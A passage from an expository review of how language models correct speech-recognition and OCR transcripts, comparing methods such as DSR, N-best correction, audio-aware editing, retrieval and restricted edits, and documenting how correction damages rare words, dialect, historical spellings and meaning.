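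The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech for a recogniser trained on real and synthetic speech. In the last row, an ordinary language model replaces the corrector and never receives the faulty transcript.

| Method | test-clean | test-other |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 2.03% | 4.44% |
| Greedy correction | 2.32% | 4.57% |
| DSR | 1.79% | 3.70% |
| DLM-sum | 1.72% | 3.53% |
| Ordinary language model with recogniser scores | 1.73% | 3.70% |

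The corrector made the transcripts worse when used greedily, but improved them when the system kept the recogniser's scores. The ordinary language model did about as well as DSR, so access to those scores mattered more here than the corrector's special training.

Koch and colleagues also counted repairs and damage word by word on test-other, using a corrector trained without the added disturbances. The recogniser got 50,278 of the 52,343 reference words right (96.1%), so a corrector needed a repair rate more than 24 times its damage rate to fix more words than it damaged.

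| Method | Repaired | Damaged | r | d | r/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 273 | 339 | 13.2% | 0.67% | 20 |
| DSR | 275 | 68 | 13.3% | 0.14% | 98 |
| DLM-sum | 392 | 114 | 19.0% | 0.23% | 84 |

DSR and greedy correction repaired almost the same number of words, so DSR's advantage came entirely from damaging 271 fewer. DLM-sum damaged somewhat more words than DSR but repaired 117 more, as one would expect if the right word was often the recogniser's second or third choice. Even with a corrector better trained through the use of disturbances, greedy correction damaged more words (451) than it repaired (416).

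One test sentence contains the surname Mestienne twice, and the recogniser garbled it differently each time, as "meieen's" and "maieiennеen". Greedy correction made the two names match by changing both to "Mahommed", a familiar name that sounds little like the original. DSR and DLM-sum also made them match, using "Mahien" and "Maien" respectively, which are wrong but closer to the sound. In the same sentence, greedy correction produced "notebook" where the reference has "note book", which both other methods got right.

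Part of the greedy method's poor score comes from four long sentences in test-other, on which the corrector trained with disturbances broke down and produced long runs of invented words. In one of them, the recogniser had made no mistakes, and the corrector added 26 words to the end. These four sentences raised that corrector's greedy WER by 0.35 percentage points, to 4.70%. Without them, it would have been about 4.35%, slightly better than the recogniser's 4.44%. However, the counts of repaired and damaged words leave out insertions, so these runs do not explain why greedy correction damaged more words than it repaired.

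The study gives less support to subtracting the prior than to keeping the evidence. Leaving out the subtraction made the results of DSR and DLM-sum only slightly worse, possibly because Koch and colleagues estimated the prior crudely, as the recogniser's average output for each word piece, ignoring the surrounding words. The corrector's score is also more than a prior, because it depends on a transcript of the recording. Adding it to the recogniser's score therefore counts some of the audio evidence twice, and the tuned weights have to allow for that as well.

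Greedy correction also does not have to do harm if its input includes more of the evidence. In another experiment, the corrector received the recogniser's five most probable choices at each position and their probabilities. Its greedy word error rate (WER) was 1.75% on test-clean and 3.91% on test-other, compared with 2.25% and 4.60% for a corrector that received only the top choice. It did not check its rewrites against the recogniser's scores.

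The way a recogniser divides words may matter for the same reason. Gu and colleagues (2024) found that greedy correction clearly improved transcripts written one character at a time. Koch and colleagues had mostly used a vocabulary of about 10,000 word pieces. They suggest that a misheard word spelled in characters often keeps some correct letters, while a wrong word piece may hide all of them. When they trained a character-based recogniser and corrector, greedy correction lowered WER from 1.98% to 1.92% on test-clean and from 4.78% to 4.55% on test-other. That recogniser was weaker than the main one on test-other, so the corrector also had more errors to repair there.

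## Language models editing speech transcripts

Most systems that edit transcripts use a general language model, such as GPT-4o or Gemini, rather than a corrector trained on one recogniser's mistakes. The model usually receives text without the recogniser's scores, so it can't weigh the text and scores together as DSR and DLM-sum do. Its information about the recording then depends on how many of the recogniser's candidate transcripts it receives.

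### Correcting from a list of candidates

A speech recogniser can pass on its few highest-scoring candidate transcripts, often five, as an *N-best list*, rather than only the top one. A language model then writes a new transcript from the list, taking words from any candidate or supplying its own. Words that appear in every candidate are probably right. Where the candidates differ, the recogniser was uncertain, and the right word may be among the alternatives.

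Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *HyPoradise* that when the top candidate transcript of a LibriSpeech recording had a word wrong, the second candidate had it right 34% of the time. They collected more than 334,000 pairs, each containing a list of candidates and the correct transcript, and used these examples to fine-tune (further train) language models.

Such a model is usually compared with an *oracle* WER, the lowest error rate possible for an editor that knows the right answer but has to work from the list. The N-best oracle picks the best complete candidate, while the compositional oracle may combine words from different candidates. If a speaker says "loss of hair" and the list contains "loss of hare" and "lots of hair", each candidate has one error, so the N-best oracle makes one error and the compositional oracle makes none.

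The table gives word error rates for LLaMA-13B, a model from Meta, after fine-tuning on lists from the Whisper recogniser.

| Speech | Recogniser | Fine-tuned LLaMA | N-best oracle | Compositional oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business news | 4.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Airline queries | 8.3% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Noisy places | 11.1% | 6.6% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| TED talks | 8.5% | 4.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
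| Telephone conversations | 15.7% | 14.1% | 12.6% | 4.2% |

LLaMA beat the N-best oracle on the first three sets, so it did more than choose the best candidate. A language model can supply a word that is missing from the candidate list. In a sentence about bankers in Hong Kong, the first two candidates had "xinnepec" and "xinepec", and GPT-3.5 correctly wrote "Sinopec", the name of a petrochemical company. A model can also beat the oracle because the test sentences were in its training data, a risk that *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) tried to control for in West Frisian.

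Models that weren't trained on the task produced smaller and less reliable gains. GPT-3.5 lowered the WER on ten of eleven test sets when it had only the lists and instructions, but never by more than 1.4 points. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt improved the result on all eleven. LLaMA-13B without fine-tuning had a WER of about 11.5% on the noisy recordings, slightly worse than the recogniser's 11.1%.

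### Editing a single transcript

In *zero-shot* editing of a single transcript, the model receives the recogniser's top candidate and an instruction to correct it, with no worked examples. It doesn't receive the other candidates, which would show where the transcription was uncertain, so it must find errors by looking for unlikely words. Kudryavtsev and colleagues note that most earlier studies of this approach found that it did harm. In one, by Gu and colleagues, every language model tested made the transcripts worse.

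Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, report an extreme case with Mandarin speech. They used the character error rate (CER), which applies the WER formula to characters, because Chinese does not put spaces between words. A plain request to correct the text raised the CER from 5.06% to 53.10% with the model DeepSeek-V2. Insertions made up 38.76 points of that total, so most of the harm came from added text. The failures they list include a model replying that it could not answer a question it was supposed to correct, continuing a story past the end of the transcript, and repeating one word over and over. Later models follow such instructions better, but they can still damage correct words.

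### What the recording adds

Kudryavtsev and colleagues, whose study produced the "loss of hair" example, measured how access to the recording changes what an editor repairs and what it damages. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash either its own first transcript of a clip, called the draft, or a conventional recogniser's transcript. Gemini edited each with the recording and without it. In a fifth condition, it transcribed the recording again without seeing any transcript.

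The study used 2,260 clips of synthetic Russian speech on scientific subjects, 270 clips from Russian audiobooks and 284 clips of English medical dictation. The table shows how many percentage points each condition cut from the WER of its starting text. The fifth condition is compared with the draft. A minus sign means the WER rose.

| What Gemini received | Synthetic Russian | Russian audiobooks | English medical |
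|---|---|---|---|
| Own draft | −2.78 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Own draft and audio | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Recogniser's transcript | 0.69 | 0.48 | −0.05 |
| Recogniser's transcript and audio | 2.17 | 1.65 | 1.52 |
| Audio only | 0.01 | 0.18 | 2.53 |

Audio clearly helped Gemini correct the recogniser's transcripts on all three sets. When Gemini corrected its own drafts, audio clearly helped only on the synthetic speech, and its effect on the other two sets was too small to distinguish from zero.

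To see what lay behind these totals, Kudryavtsev and colleagues split each change in WER into three parts:

reduction in WER = (repaired words − damaged words + insertions removed) ÷ words in the reference

The first two parts are (1 − p)r and p·d from the break-even formula, where p is the share of reference words that are correct in the input. Insertions need a separate term because an inserted word matches no word in the reference. The insertion term is negative if the editor adds more surplus words than it removes.

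The split misses edits that replace one wrong word with another. In one clip the speaker said "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, and the recogniser wrote "oxyconosol". Gemini, which didn't have the audio, changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. The new error is far more dangerous than the old one, but the WER and all three parts stay the same.

The next table shows the effect of adding audio. The second column gives the whole-transcript damage rate, which is the share of error-free transcripts to which Gemini added at least one error. The other columns give changes in percentage points of reference words.

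| Input | Correct transcripts broken, without → with audio | Repairs | Damage | Insertions removed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, synthetic Russian | 31.9% → 2.6% | −0.15 | −2.83 | +0.24 | +2.92 |
| Draft, audiobooks | 16.3% → 1.0% | −0.50 | −0.88 | +0.08 | +0.45 |
| Draft, medical | 12.8% → 2.3% | −0.74 | −1.72 | −1.08 | −0.09 |
| Recogniser, synthetic Russian | 18.1% → 2.6% | +0.09 | −1.31 | +0.08 | +1.48 |
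| Recogniser, audiobooks | 4.0% → 3.0% | +0.95 | −0.18 | +0.05 | +1.18 |
| Recogniser, medical | 13.8% → 6.9% | +1.25 | −0.71 | −0.40 | +1.57 |

Gemini introduced errors into between 13% and 32% of its own correct drafts when it edited without audio, compared with between 1% and 3% when it had audio. This difference is barely visible in the net gains for audiobooks and medical dictation, partly because Gemini also made fewer repairs to its own drafts when it had audio.

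Adding audio to the recogniser's transcripts increased repairs, which rose from 2.06% to 3.31% of reference words on medical dictation. Kudryavtsev and colleagues suggest that the recording is new evidence about another system's transcript but adds little to a draft the model made from that recording. They offer this as a hypothesis because the two kinds of input also differed in error rates and prompts.

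Much of the damage from editing without audio was to technical vocabulary. In the synthetic Russian set, Gemini's drafts contained 69.0% of the scientific terms the speakers used. Editing without audio cut this *domain-term recall* to 66.1%, close to the conventional recogniser's 65.5%, while editing with audio kept it at 69.3%. Editing without audio also raised the character error rate almost fourfold, from 0.67% to 2.57%, while the word error rate roughly doubled. This suggests that Gemini replaced whole words rather than just adjusting their spelling.

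Editing the recogniser's transcripts raised term recall to 67.5% without audio and 69.7% with it. So the model's knowledge of vocabulary helped when the input contained more incorrect terms.

#### Spelling conventions in the medical set

Editing with audio did 1.72 points less damage to the medical drafts than editing without it, but the word error rate did not improve. The drafts contained surplus words equal to 4.47% of the reference transcript. Editing without audio reduced this to 3.29%, while editing with audio reduced it only to 4.37%.

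Many of these surplus words came from compounds spelled as two words. The reference has "postoperative" and "10mg" where the draft has "post operative" and "10 mg", and the scoring counts each split as a wrong word plus an insertion. Of the 182 inserted words in the drafts, 77 were halves of such compounds. That number was 40 after editing without audio and 80 after editing with it. The version edited with audio also contained 14 spoken fillers such as "uh", compared with 6 in the drafts, though the speaker may well have said them.

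Joining a compound word that the transcript had split counts as a repair and also removes an insertion, so the editor without audio gained twice for matching the reference's style. Kudryavtsev and colleagues say that ignoring compounds and fillers in the scoring could reverse the result. But some of the repairs lost when the editor had audio were corrections of real errors. Gemini changed "forxa" to the correct drug name, "forxiga", when it had no audio, but left the error in place when it did.

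#### Other models and the limits of the comparison

The pattern did not hold for Voxtral-Small-24B, an open model tested on 659 of the clips. Without audio, Voxtral rarely edited its own drafts. It reduced the errors in only 1.5% to 3.8% of the faulty ones, compared with 24% to 28% for Gemini. Adding audio increased Voxtral's repairs in all six comparisons, including those with its own drafts. Damage fell in three comparisons and rose in three, but a model that makes so few edits does little damage for audio to prevent.

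A language model can still over-edit a transcript when it has the audio. GPT Audio, an OpenAI model, received the recogniser's transcripts with the recordings and raised the word error rate (WER) by more than eight points on two of the three sets.

The study's main weakness is that the instructions changed along with the audio. With audio, Gemini was told to transcribe the recording, using the text as a guide. Without audio, it was told to correct likely mistakes and, for the recogniser's transcripts, not to add or delete words. That rule prevents repairs such as changing "see you soon" to "seizure", so the number of extra repairs made with audio is an upper limit on what the recording contributed.

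Kudryavtsev and colleagues argue that the difference in prompts makes the fall in damage more convincing, because the prompts without audio were stricter. That is plausible, though a request to correct mistakes may itself lead a model to find some. Wording can have a large effect, as the audio-only condition differed from the original draft only in its prompt and lowered the medical WER by 2.53 points.

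When Gemini had the recording, it may also have transcribed the clip again instead of editing the draft, which would have produced much the same text, with few repairs and little damage. The shares of broken transcripts on the audiobook and medical sets are uncertain because they are based on few error-free inputs and include changes that affect only spelling. The synthetic set is much larger, but 79% of its drafts were already perfect, and editing could only have made those worse.

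### Weak and strong recognisers

*The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) compared several recognisers on the same 191 simulated consultations between doctors and patients, so its results show how the starting error rate affects correction. The consultations came from Nigeria (25, the Intron Health set), the United Kingdom (57, PriMock57) and the United States (109, the Fareez set). The editor saw ten lines of text at a time, with examples of good corrections but no audio. The table gives the average WER before and after editing by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

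| Recogniser | Nigeria | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 27.4% → 23.9% | 18.4% → 12.2% | 14.2% → 8.5% |
| Canary-1B | 24.2% → 21.0% | 20.7% → 15.3% | 14.9% → 9.8% |
| Soniox | 17.5% → 16.3% | 12.1% → 11.7% | 8.1% → 8.3% |
| Amazon Transcribe Medical | 14.2% → 18.2% | 10.0% → 12.1% | 6.3% → 7.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.2% → 12.9% | 9.3% → 10.4% | 6.2% → 9.8% |

Editing improved transcripts from the two weakest recognisers in every country and worsened those from the two strongest, as the break-even condition predicts. Gemini's own transcripts got worse in all three countries, but self-correction can't be the whole explanation, since the same happened to Amazon's.

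The starting error rate alone does not determine whether editing helps. Amazon's Nigerian transcripts and Azure's American ones both started at 14.2%, but editing raised Amazon's rate to 18.2% and lowered Azure's to 8.5%. The two sets differ in accent, subject matter and kinds of error. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer* (2026) reports slightly larger gains where the starting WER was lower, and suggests that transcripts with fewer errors are easier to correct. An editor needs some correct context, so it may fix a larger share of the errors in a better transcript.

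Editing a weaker recogniser's output did not beat Gemini's unedited transcripts in any of the three countries. A hospital choosing a system would have gained more from a better recogniser than from an editor.

The models also corrected some kinds of error better than others. When Gemini edited Canary-1B's transcripts, it fixed about two thirds of the wrong medical terms that differed from the right ones by fewer than five characters. The models did well on misspellings such as "fexifenadine" for the allergy drug fexofenadine, but struggled when the recogniser had written a different, plausible term. In the Nigerian set, editing removed 44 substitutions among medication names but inserted 12 medications that the speakers had not mentioned, which someone reading the patient's notes could mistake for real prescriptions.

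### Checking before and after an edit

One way to limit damage is to split editing into stages and keep the original text unless an edit passes each one. Fang and colleagues first ask the model whether a sentence contains an error, and leave the sentence unchanged if the model finds none. If it finds one, the model locates the suspect word, works out its pronunciation, lists words that sound similar and picks the one that fits. It repeats these steps until its confidence is higher for the new sentence than for the old one, or until it runs out of attempts. A final check rejects edits that have the wrong format or skip a reasoning step.

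The table shows what happened as they added each stage, using DeepSeek-V2 on Mandarin recordings.

| Method | CER | Substituted | Deleted | Inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 5.06% | 4.65% | 0.29% | 0.12% |
| Plain request | 53.10% | 9.76% | 4.56% | 38.76% |
| Error detection added | 8.19% | 4.71% | 1.62% | 2.10% |
| Reasoning steps added | 7.05% | 5.41% | 0.95% | 0.68% |
| Repeated attempts added | 4.89% | 4.02% | 0.63% | 0.27% |
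| Final check added | 4.69% | 4.00% | 0.49% | 0.20% |

Detection removed most of the damage from editing, but the edited transcript was no better than the original until the model could also reject its own edits. GPT-4o did better with the full method, reaching 4.32%.

The full method with DeepSeek-V2 flagged 2,043 sentences. It abandoned 128 of them, rejected its edits to another 347, and changed the remaining 1,568. The changes made 383 wrong sentences fully correct and introduced errors into 98 correct ones. Fang and colleagues do not report how many of the 475 discarded edits would have been repairs. The final check lowered all three kinds of error, so its rejections prevented more errors than they preserved.

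### Restricting edits to similar sounds

An editor can also do less damage if it may replace a word only with one that sounds similar. *Graph-Based Phonetic Error Correction of Noisy ASR* (Singh, Zaki and colleagues, 2026) flags up to five words to which a language model assigns low probability in context. A second model, trained on which sounds are easily confused, proposes replacements for each, and a language model chooses among these and the original word.

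On recordings with added noise, this cut the WER from 60% to 32% in English, 47% to 34% in Spanish, 57% to 39% in Telugu and 47% to 31% in Hindi. Fang and colleagues' staged method reached 39%, 36%, 44% and 34% on the same recordings. These transcripts had so many errors that even a fairly inaccurate editor could fix as many as it introduced, so the results do not show how the method would affect a good transcript.

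The restriction also prevents some repairs, because the editor can't choose the right word if it isn't among the proposed replacements. In a separate English test, the word error rate fell from 40% to 15% on samples with similar-sounding substitutions, but only from 73% to 71% on samples with missing words, because a missing word leaves nothing to replace. Offering 20 candidate sounds instead of 10 reduced errors, but offering 30 increased them again, probably because the extra candidates were mostly wrong.

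In *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words*, Yamashita, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) gave the editor the transcript along with a simple phonetic spelling of it, such as "thuh sun iz rahy-zing", and left it free to write any word. To train the editor, they had a language model compose sentences containing rare words, turned these into synthetic speech, and used the mistakes the recogniser made in transcribing it.

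On Japanese medical reports, the recogniser transcribed only 27.6% of the rare words correctly. The trained editor raised this to 85.0%, and to 87.4% when it also had the phonetic spelling, so most of the gain came from training. The character error rate fell from 18.8% to 7.8%. The editor also introduced a few more rare words that nobody had said, and the share of rare words in the output that were correct fell from 99.1% to 97.0%.

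The wrong kind of phonetic detail made the transcripts worse. When the detail was written in the International Phonetic Alphabet, the editor found 90.5% of the rare words in one set of Japanese talks, but the character error rate (CER) rose from 15.5% to 27.3%. Yamashita and colleagues think that the notation was too complex and that the editor overfitted to the rare words.

### Looking up names and terms

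Retrieval gives the editing model information about words it would otherwise be unlikely to produce. *DeRAGEC* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025) searches a database of three million names for the ten that sound most like a name in the transcript. On short recordings of volunteers reading aloud, GPT-4o-mini without these names lowered the word error rate from 7.7% to 6.9%. Adding all ten names raised it to 7.1%, because most were irrelevant and could mislead the model.

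Im and colleagues therefore had the model filter the names first, using how closely each one matched the sound, a one-line definition and worked examples of the reasoning. This lowered the WER to 6.2%. Filtering rarely removed the correct name, which was among the candidates 84.1% of the time before filtering and 83.9% after. Sound was important evidence, since the share of names Llama-3.1-70B got right in voice commands fell from 80.7% to 69.7% when it filtered by definition alone.

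A system can also look up the recogniser's past mistakes. In *Error-Aware TF-IDF Retrieval-Augmented Generation for ASR Error Correction*, Jafari-Raddani (2026) searches a store of earlier Persian transcripts and their corrections. An ordinary search favours entries that share many words with the new transcript, even if the recogniser always gets those words right. Jafari-Raddani instead gives each word the weight

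0.1 + 1.9 × (times wrong ÷ times written)

A word has a weight of 0.1 if it is always right when the recogniser writes it, and 1.05 if it is wrong half the time. These weights give the editor some of the information about typical confusions that the "Cerebyx" calculation needed. Ordinary search lowered the WER from 23.06% to 21.95%, and weighted search lowered it to 18.83%. The study reports no separate figures for damage or missed repairs.

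Looking up terms does not make up for an editing model that can't do the task. In *Game-Oriented ASR Error Correction via RAG-Enhanced LLM*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) corrected transcripts of Chinese players' speech by giving a small fine-tuned language model the output of three speech recognisers and a table of game terms with their usual misrecognitions. The character error rate fell from 9.87% to 3.65%. It was 6.79% without the table and 6.84% with only the best of the three recognisers. Without fine-tuning it was 13.66%, higher than with no editing.

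The tightest restriction allows only edits that insert a phrase from an approved list. *RECOVER* (Kumar and Sachdeva, 2026) applies this to company earnings calls, with a list of 1,013 names of people, organisations and products. A language model receives five versions of the transcript and proposes replacements. A program rejects any that are not on the list or differ too much in spelling from the original, and a language model then reviews the rest.

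With GPT-4o, this cut the word error rate (WER) on names from 15.88% to 9.76%, while the overall WER barely changed, from 12.34% to 12.39%. The system found 87.4% of the names that speakers said, up from 78.9%. But it can still choose the wrong word from the list, and the share of the names it wrote that were right fell from 92.7% to 89.8%.

Kumar and Sachdeva also measured how much the restrictions limit repairs. Using the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, their restricted system reached a WER of 11.40% on names. The same model with the same list and no restrictions did better, at 10.60%. But the unrestricted model changed 5.85% of all words, although names make up only 1.75% of them, and added 1,502 deletions. The restricted system changed 0.21% of words and added 396 deletions.

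The repairs also depend on the list being complete. With all 1,013 names, the restricted system removed 28% of the errors on names, but with a random quarter of the names it removed only 8%. The overall WER hardly changed, because a name missing from the list stays as the recogniser wrote it. Kumar and Sachdeva warn that a list with few names from some languages or communities would improve transcripts for everyone else and leave those speakers with the original errors.

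## When correction replaces true but unusual content

A corrector that sees only the text finds mistakes by looking for unlikely words, but rare surnames, old spellings, dialect words and surprising facts are unlikely too. The odds calculation for "Cerebyx" showed how a corrector can wrongly replace one such word. Over a whole document, the damage is concentrated in a small part of the text, so it barely changes an average.

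In this invented example, a corrector edits a transcript of 10,000 words, of which 200 are rare.

| | Common words | Rare words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 9,300 of 9,800 | 140 of 200 | 9,440 of 10,000 |
| Repaired | 200 of 500 | 6 of 60 | 206 of 560 |
| Damaged | 40 of 9,300 | 56 of 140 | 96 of 9,440 |
| Right after | 9,460 | 90 | 9,550 |
| Accuracy | 94.9% → 96.5% | 70% → 45% | 94.4% → 95.5% |

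Overall accuracy rises by 1.1 points, but accuracy on rare words falls by 25 points. The damage rate is 1% overall, 0.4% on common words and 40% on rare words. Rare words make up 2% of the text but account for 58% of the damage. Someone searching for an unusual name would do better with the uncorrected transcript.

The repair rate in the example is also lower for rare words, and there is reason to expect the same in practice. *PMF-CEC* (2025) notes that recognisers often write a rare word as a more common one that sounds similar. Such a mistake looks normal, so nothing prompts a corrector to change it, whereas a rare word that the recogniser got right stands out. In the medical consultations studied by Adedeji and colleagues, for example, models struggled to correct confusion between two real drugs, metformin (for diabetes) and warfarin (a blood thinner).

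### Rare words in speech

In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) measured how recogniser errors depend on word frequency. They ran three recognisers on human recordings of 500 sentences from LibriSpeech and of sentences from FLEURS, which has more names and numbers. The table shows the share of words that one recogniser, OWSM v3.1, missed.

| How often the word occurs in English | LibriSpeech | FLEURS |
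|---|---|---|
| Common: at least once in 32,000 words | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Middling: down to once in 320,000 | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Rare: down to once in 3.2 million | 8.9% | 27.0% |
| Very rare: less often than that | 32.9% | 66.7% |

The other two recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, missed 31.8% and 30.3% of the very rare LibriSpeech words. Spelling differences count as misses, so these rates include some words that a listener would accept, such as "Bessie" for "Bessy". The FLEURS figure for very rare words comes from only 60 words.

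At least one of the other two recognisers correctly transcribed 54% of the LibriSpeech words that OWSM missed from the same recordings. The audio therefore probably contained enough information to identify many of these words, although a recogniser may also guess a word from context. But all three recognisers missed 21.6% of the very rare words in LibriSpeech and 41.7% of those in FLEURS, so comparing their transcripts could not have recovered these.

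Developers also use recognisers to test speech synthesisers. A recogniser transcribes the synthetic speech, and any difference from the script counts as an error. When OWSM was the only recogniser, two synthesisers appeared to get 10.1% and 13.4% of very rare words wrong. When Borodin and colleagues counted a word as wrong only if all three recognisers missed it, the figures fell to 3.4% and 4.7%. Adding recognisers in this way can only lower the count, but the size of the fall suggests that many of the apparent errors were recognition errors. For common words, the error rate was at most 0.2% by either method.

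### Old spellings and foreign words in scanned documents

*Optical character recognition* (OCR) turns an image of a page into text. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026) write in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* that libraries hold millions of pages that older OCR programs read badly, and that processing them all again is impractical for most institutions. A language model can clean up the existing text instead, but it has learned mostly from modern writing.

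Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025), in *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, tested seven models on 200 passages from eighteenth-century English books and 200 from Finnish newspapers published between 1836 and 1918. The models received the OCR text without the page images. Before correction, the character error rate (CER) was about 7% in the English collection and 9% in the Finnish one. The table gives the average relative change in CER for three of the models, and then for GPT-4o under stricter scoring.

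| Model and scoring | English | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.1% lower | 11.9% lower |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.7% lower | 47.0% higher |
| Gemma-2-27B | 35.6% lower | 19.1% higher |
| GPT-4o, with modernised letters counted as errors | 34.9% lower | 10.1% higher |

In the first three rows, certain old and modern letters count as the same. English printers of the period used a long s, "ſ", in many places where modern English has "s", and older Finnish often has "w" where modern Finnish has "v". GPT-4o tended to write the modern letters. Its Finnish output was better than the OCR text for someone who only wants to read the newspapers, but worse than no correction for someone who needs the letters as printed.

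Old spelling does not explain all of the Finnish results. None of the open models officially supported Finnish, and they all raised the CER even when modern letters counted as correct. The models were also from 2024. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) tested newer ones, including Gemini 3.1 and Qwen3.7, on historical newspapers and reached a CER as low as 1.53% and a WER as low as 4.93%. Smaller models still tended to add text instead of correcting the existing text.

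A model can replace a whole word as well as a letter. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) uses Spanish scholarship on the Visigothic kingdom that contains the Latin word "possessores" (landholders). An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 changed it to "poseedores", the ordinary Spanish word for owners, although the prompt said to preserve the original content exactly. The prompt also asked the model to correct spelling mistakes, and the Latin word looks like one in a Spanish sentence. The model also failed to correct "vándulos", an OCR error for "vándalos" (Vandals).

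Gómez Rey and colleagues added this correction step to five text extraction methods, and it lowered accuracy every time. With Marker, the best extraction program, the share of correct characters fell from 98.70% to 82.82%. With the OCR program Tesseract, it fell from 89.06% to 78.77%.

Modernised vocabulary can account for only part of these losses. On clean scans, Marker's accuracy fell from 99.56% to 51.66%, far more than swapping some Latin words for Spanish ones would cause. The model also added explanations to the text and "fixed" errors that did not exist. The averages show that this small model was unsafe to use for correction, but they do not show how much of the harm came from normalising correct words.

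*Comparing OCR Pipelines for Folkloristic Text Digitization* (Machidon and Machidon, 2025) found similar substitutions when GPT-4 corrected Slovene texts. GPT-4 replaced the dialect word "storjice" (stories) with the standard "zgodbe". In a nineteenth-century farming newspaper, it replaced "žlahnega" (noble) with "glavnega" (main), which changes the meaning. On clean scans of a modern children's magazine, it repaired line breaks and punctuation without any such changes. The comparison was made by reading the texts and gives no rates, but the contrast is consistent with a model mainly altering language that differs from its training text.

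### Dialect and hesitations

Recognisers can also normalise dialect. Borodin and colleagues mention that all three of their recognisers changed "hisself" to "himself", so a system that looks for disagreements between recognisers would find none here.

Language models show a related preference for standard American English over African American English (AAE), which has its own consistent grammar. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) paired 17,479 AAE tweets with standard American English versions written by Gemini 3 Flash. Six open models received the beginning of a tweet and chose between an AAE continuation and a standard one. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

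All six models leaned towards standard English even after an opening in African American English (AAE). The strongest trigger was negative concord, the use of several negative words for a single negation, as in "ain't nobody". The experiment tested how models continue a text, so it doesn't measure how often an editor would rewrite dialect. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) reviews earlier work that provides some evidence on rewriting. In that work, models converting text between AAE and mainstream English routinely failed to preserve the meaning and tone of the AAE, and African American users described AI writing tools as alienating.

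Fillers such as "um" are common in speech but rare in edited writing, and many recognisers leave them out to make transcripts easier to read. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) tested five recognisers on stories told by 22 learners of English, who used 157 fillers in total. With its normal settings, Whisper kept 2.5% of the fillers. AssemblyAI, set to retain them, kept 98.7% but only 22.5% of the words that speakers repeated. These omissions matter to a teacher who uses the transcript to assess fluency.

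Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam (2026), in *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification*, measured what such cleaning removes. They trained classifiers to label the function of each utterance, such as asking a question or showing that one is listening, then repeated the training and testing on cleaned transcripts. The cleaning followed fixed rules and involved no corrector's judgement. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which penalises both missed and false labels and weights every type of utterance equally.

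| Classifier and recordings | Original | Fillers and words like "uh-huh" removed | Heavy cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, meetings | 0.593 | 0.550 | 0.485 |
| BERT, telephone conversations | 0.440 | 0.449 | 0.387 |
| RoBERTa, call centre | 0.745 | 0.697 | 0.698 |

Heavy cleaning lowered the score for every neural classifier on every set, but removing only the fillers had mixed effects on the telephone conversations. In meetings, a simpler classifier found 31.3% of the utterances in which people hold off before answering with the original transcripts, but only 10.4% without fillers.

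The loss also depended on which words Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam removed. When they removed only "um", "uh" and "erm", the loss persisted in the meetings but nearly disappeared for most classifiers on the call-centre recordings. With the longer list, they had also deleted expressions like "uh-huh" from those recordings, and such expressions are often all a listener says.

### Changes of meaning in copy-editing

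Opinions and their wording can also be unusual. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to correcting only its grammar.

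One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the quoted words to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison and no longer supports the student's conclusion. The edit also removed "perhaps".

Abdulhai and colleagues also counted parts of speech. The table shows how much the models changed the students' drafts.

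| Instruction | Adjectives | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| General revision | 57% to 90% more | 40% to 60% fewer |
| Minimal edits | 40% to 87% more | 31% to 56% fewer |

The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Asking the models for minimal edits reduced their changes only a little. Fewer pronouns often meant less first-person writing, and different models moved the essays towards the same impersonal style and more favourable view of the cars.

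The expert comments covered content as well as wording, so they may have encouraged some rewriting. But the emotional tone of the essays shifted even more when the models edited without the comments. The study doesn't report how often a grammar edit reversed a claim, so the example shows only that this can happen. The study also used three smaller, cheaper models, and a larger model might follow the instruction better.

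### Facts that are newer than the model's training

A model can mistake a true statement for an error when the statement describes something that happened after the model's *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) gives the example of the boxer George Foreman, who died on March 21, 2025. A model with older data may reply that Foreman is still alive. If the same model edited a new article that referred to "the late George Foreman", it could wrongly remove "late".

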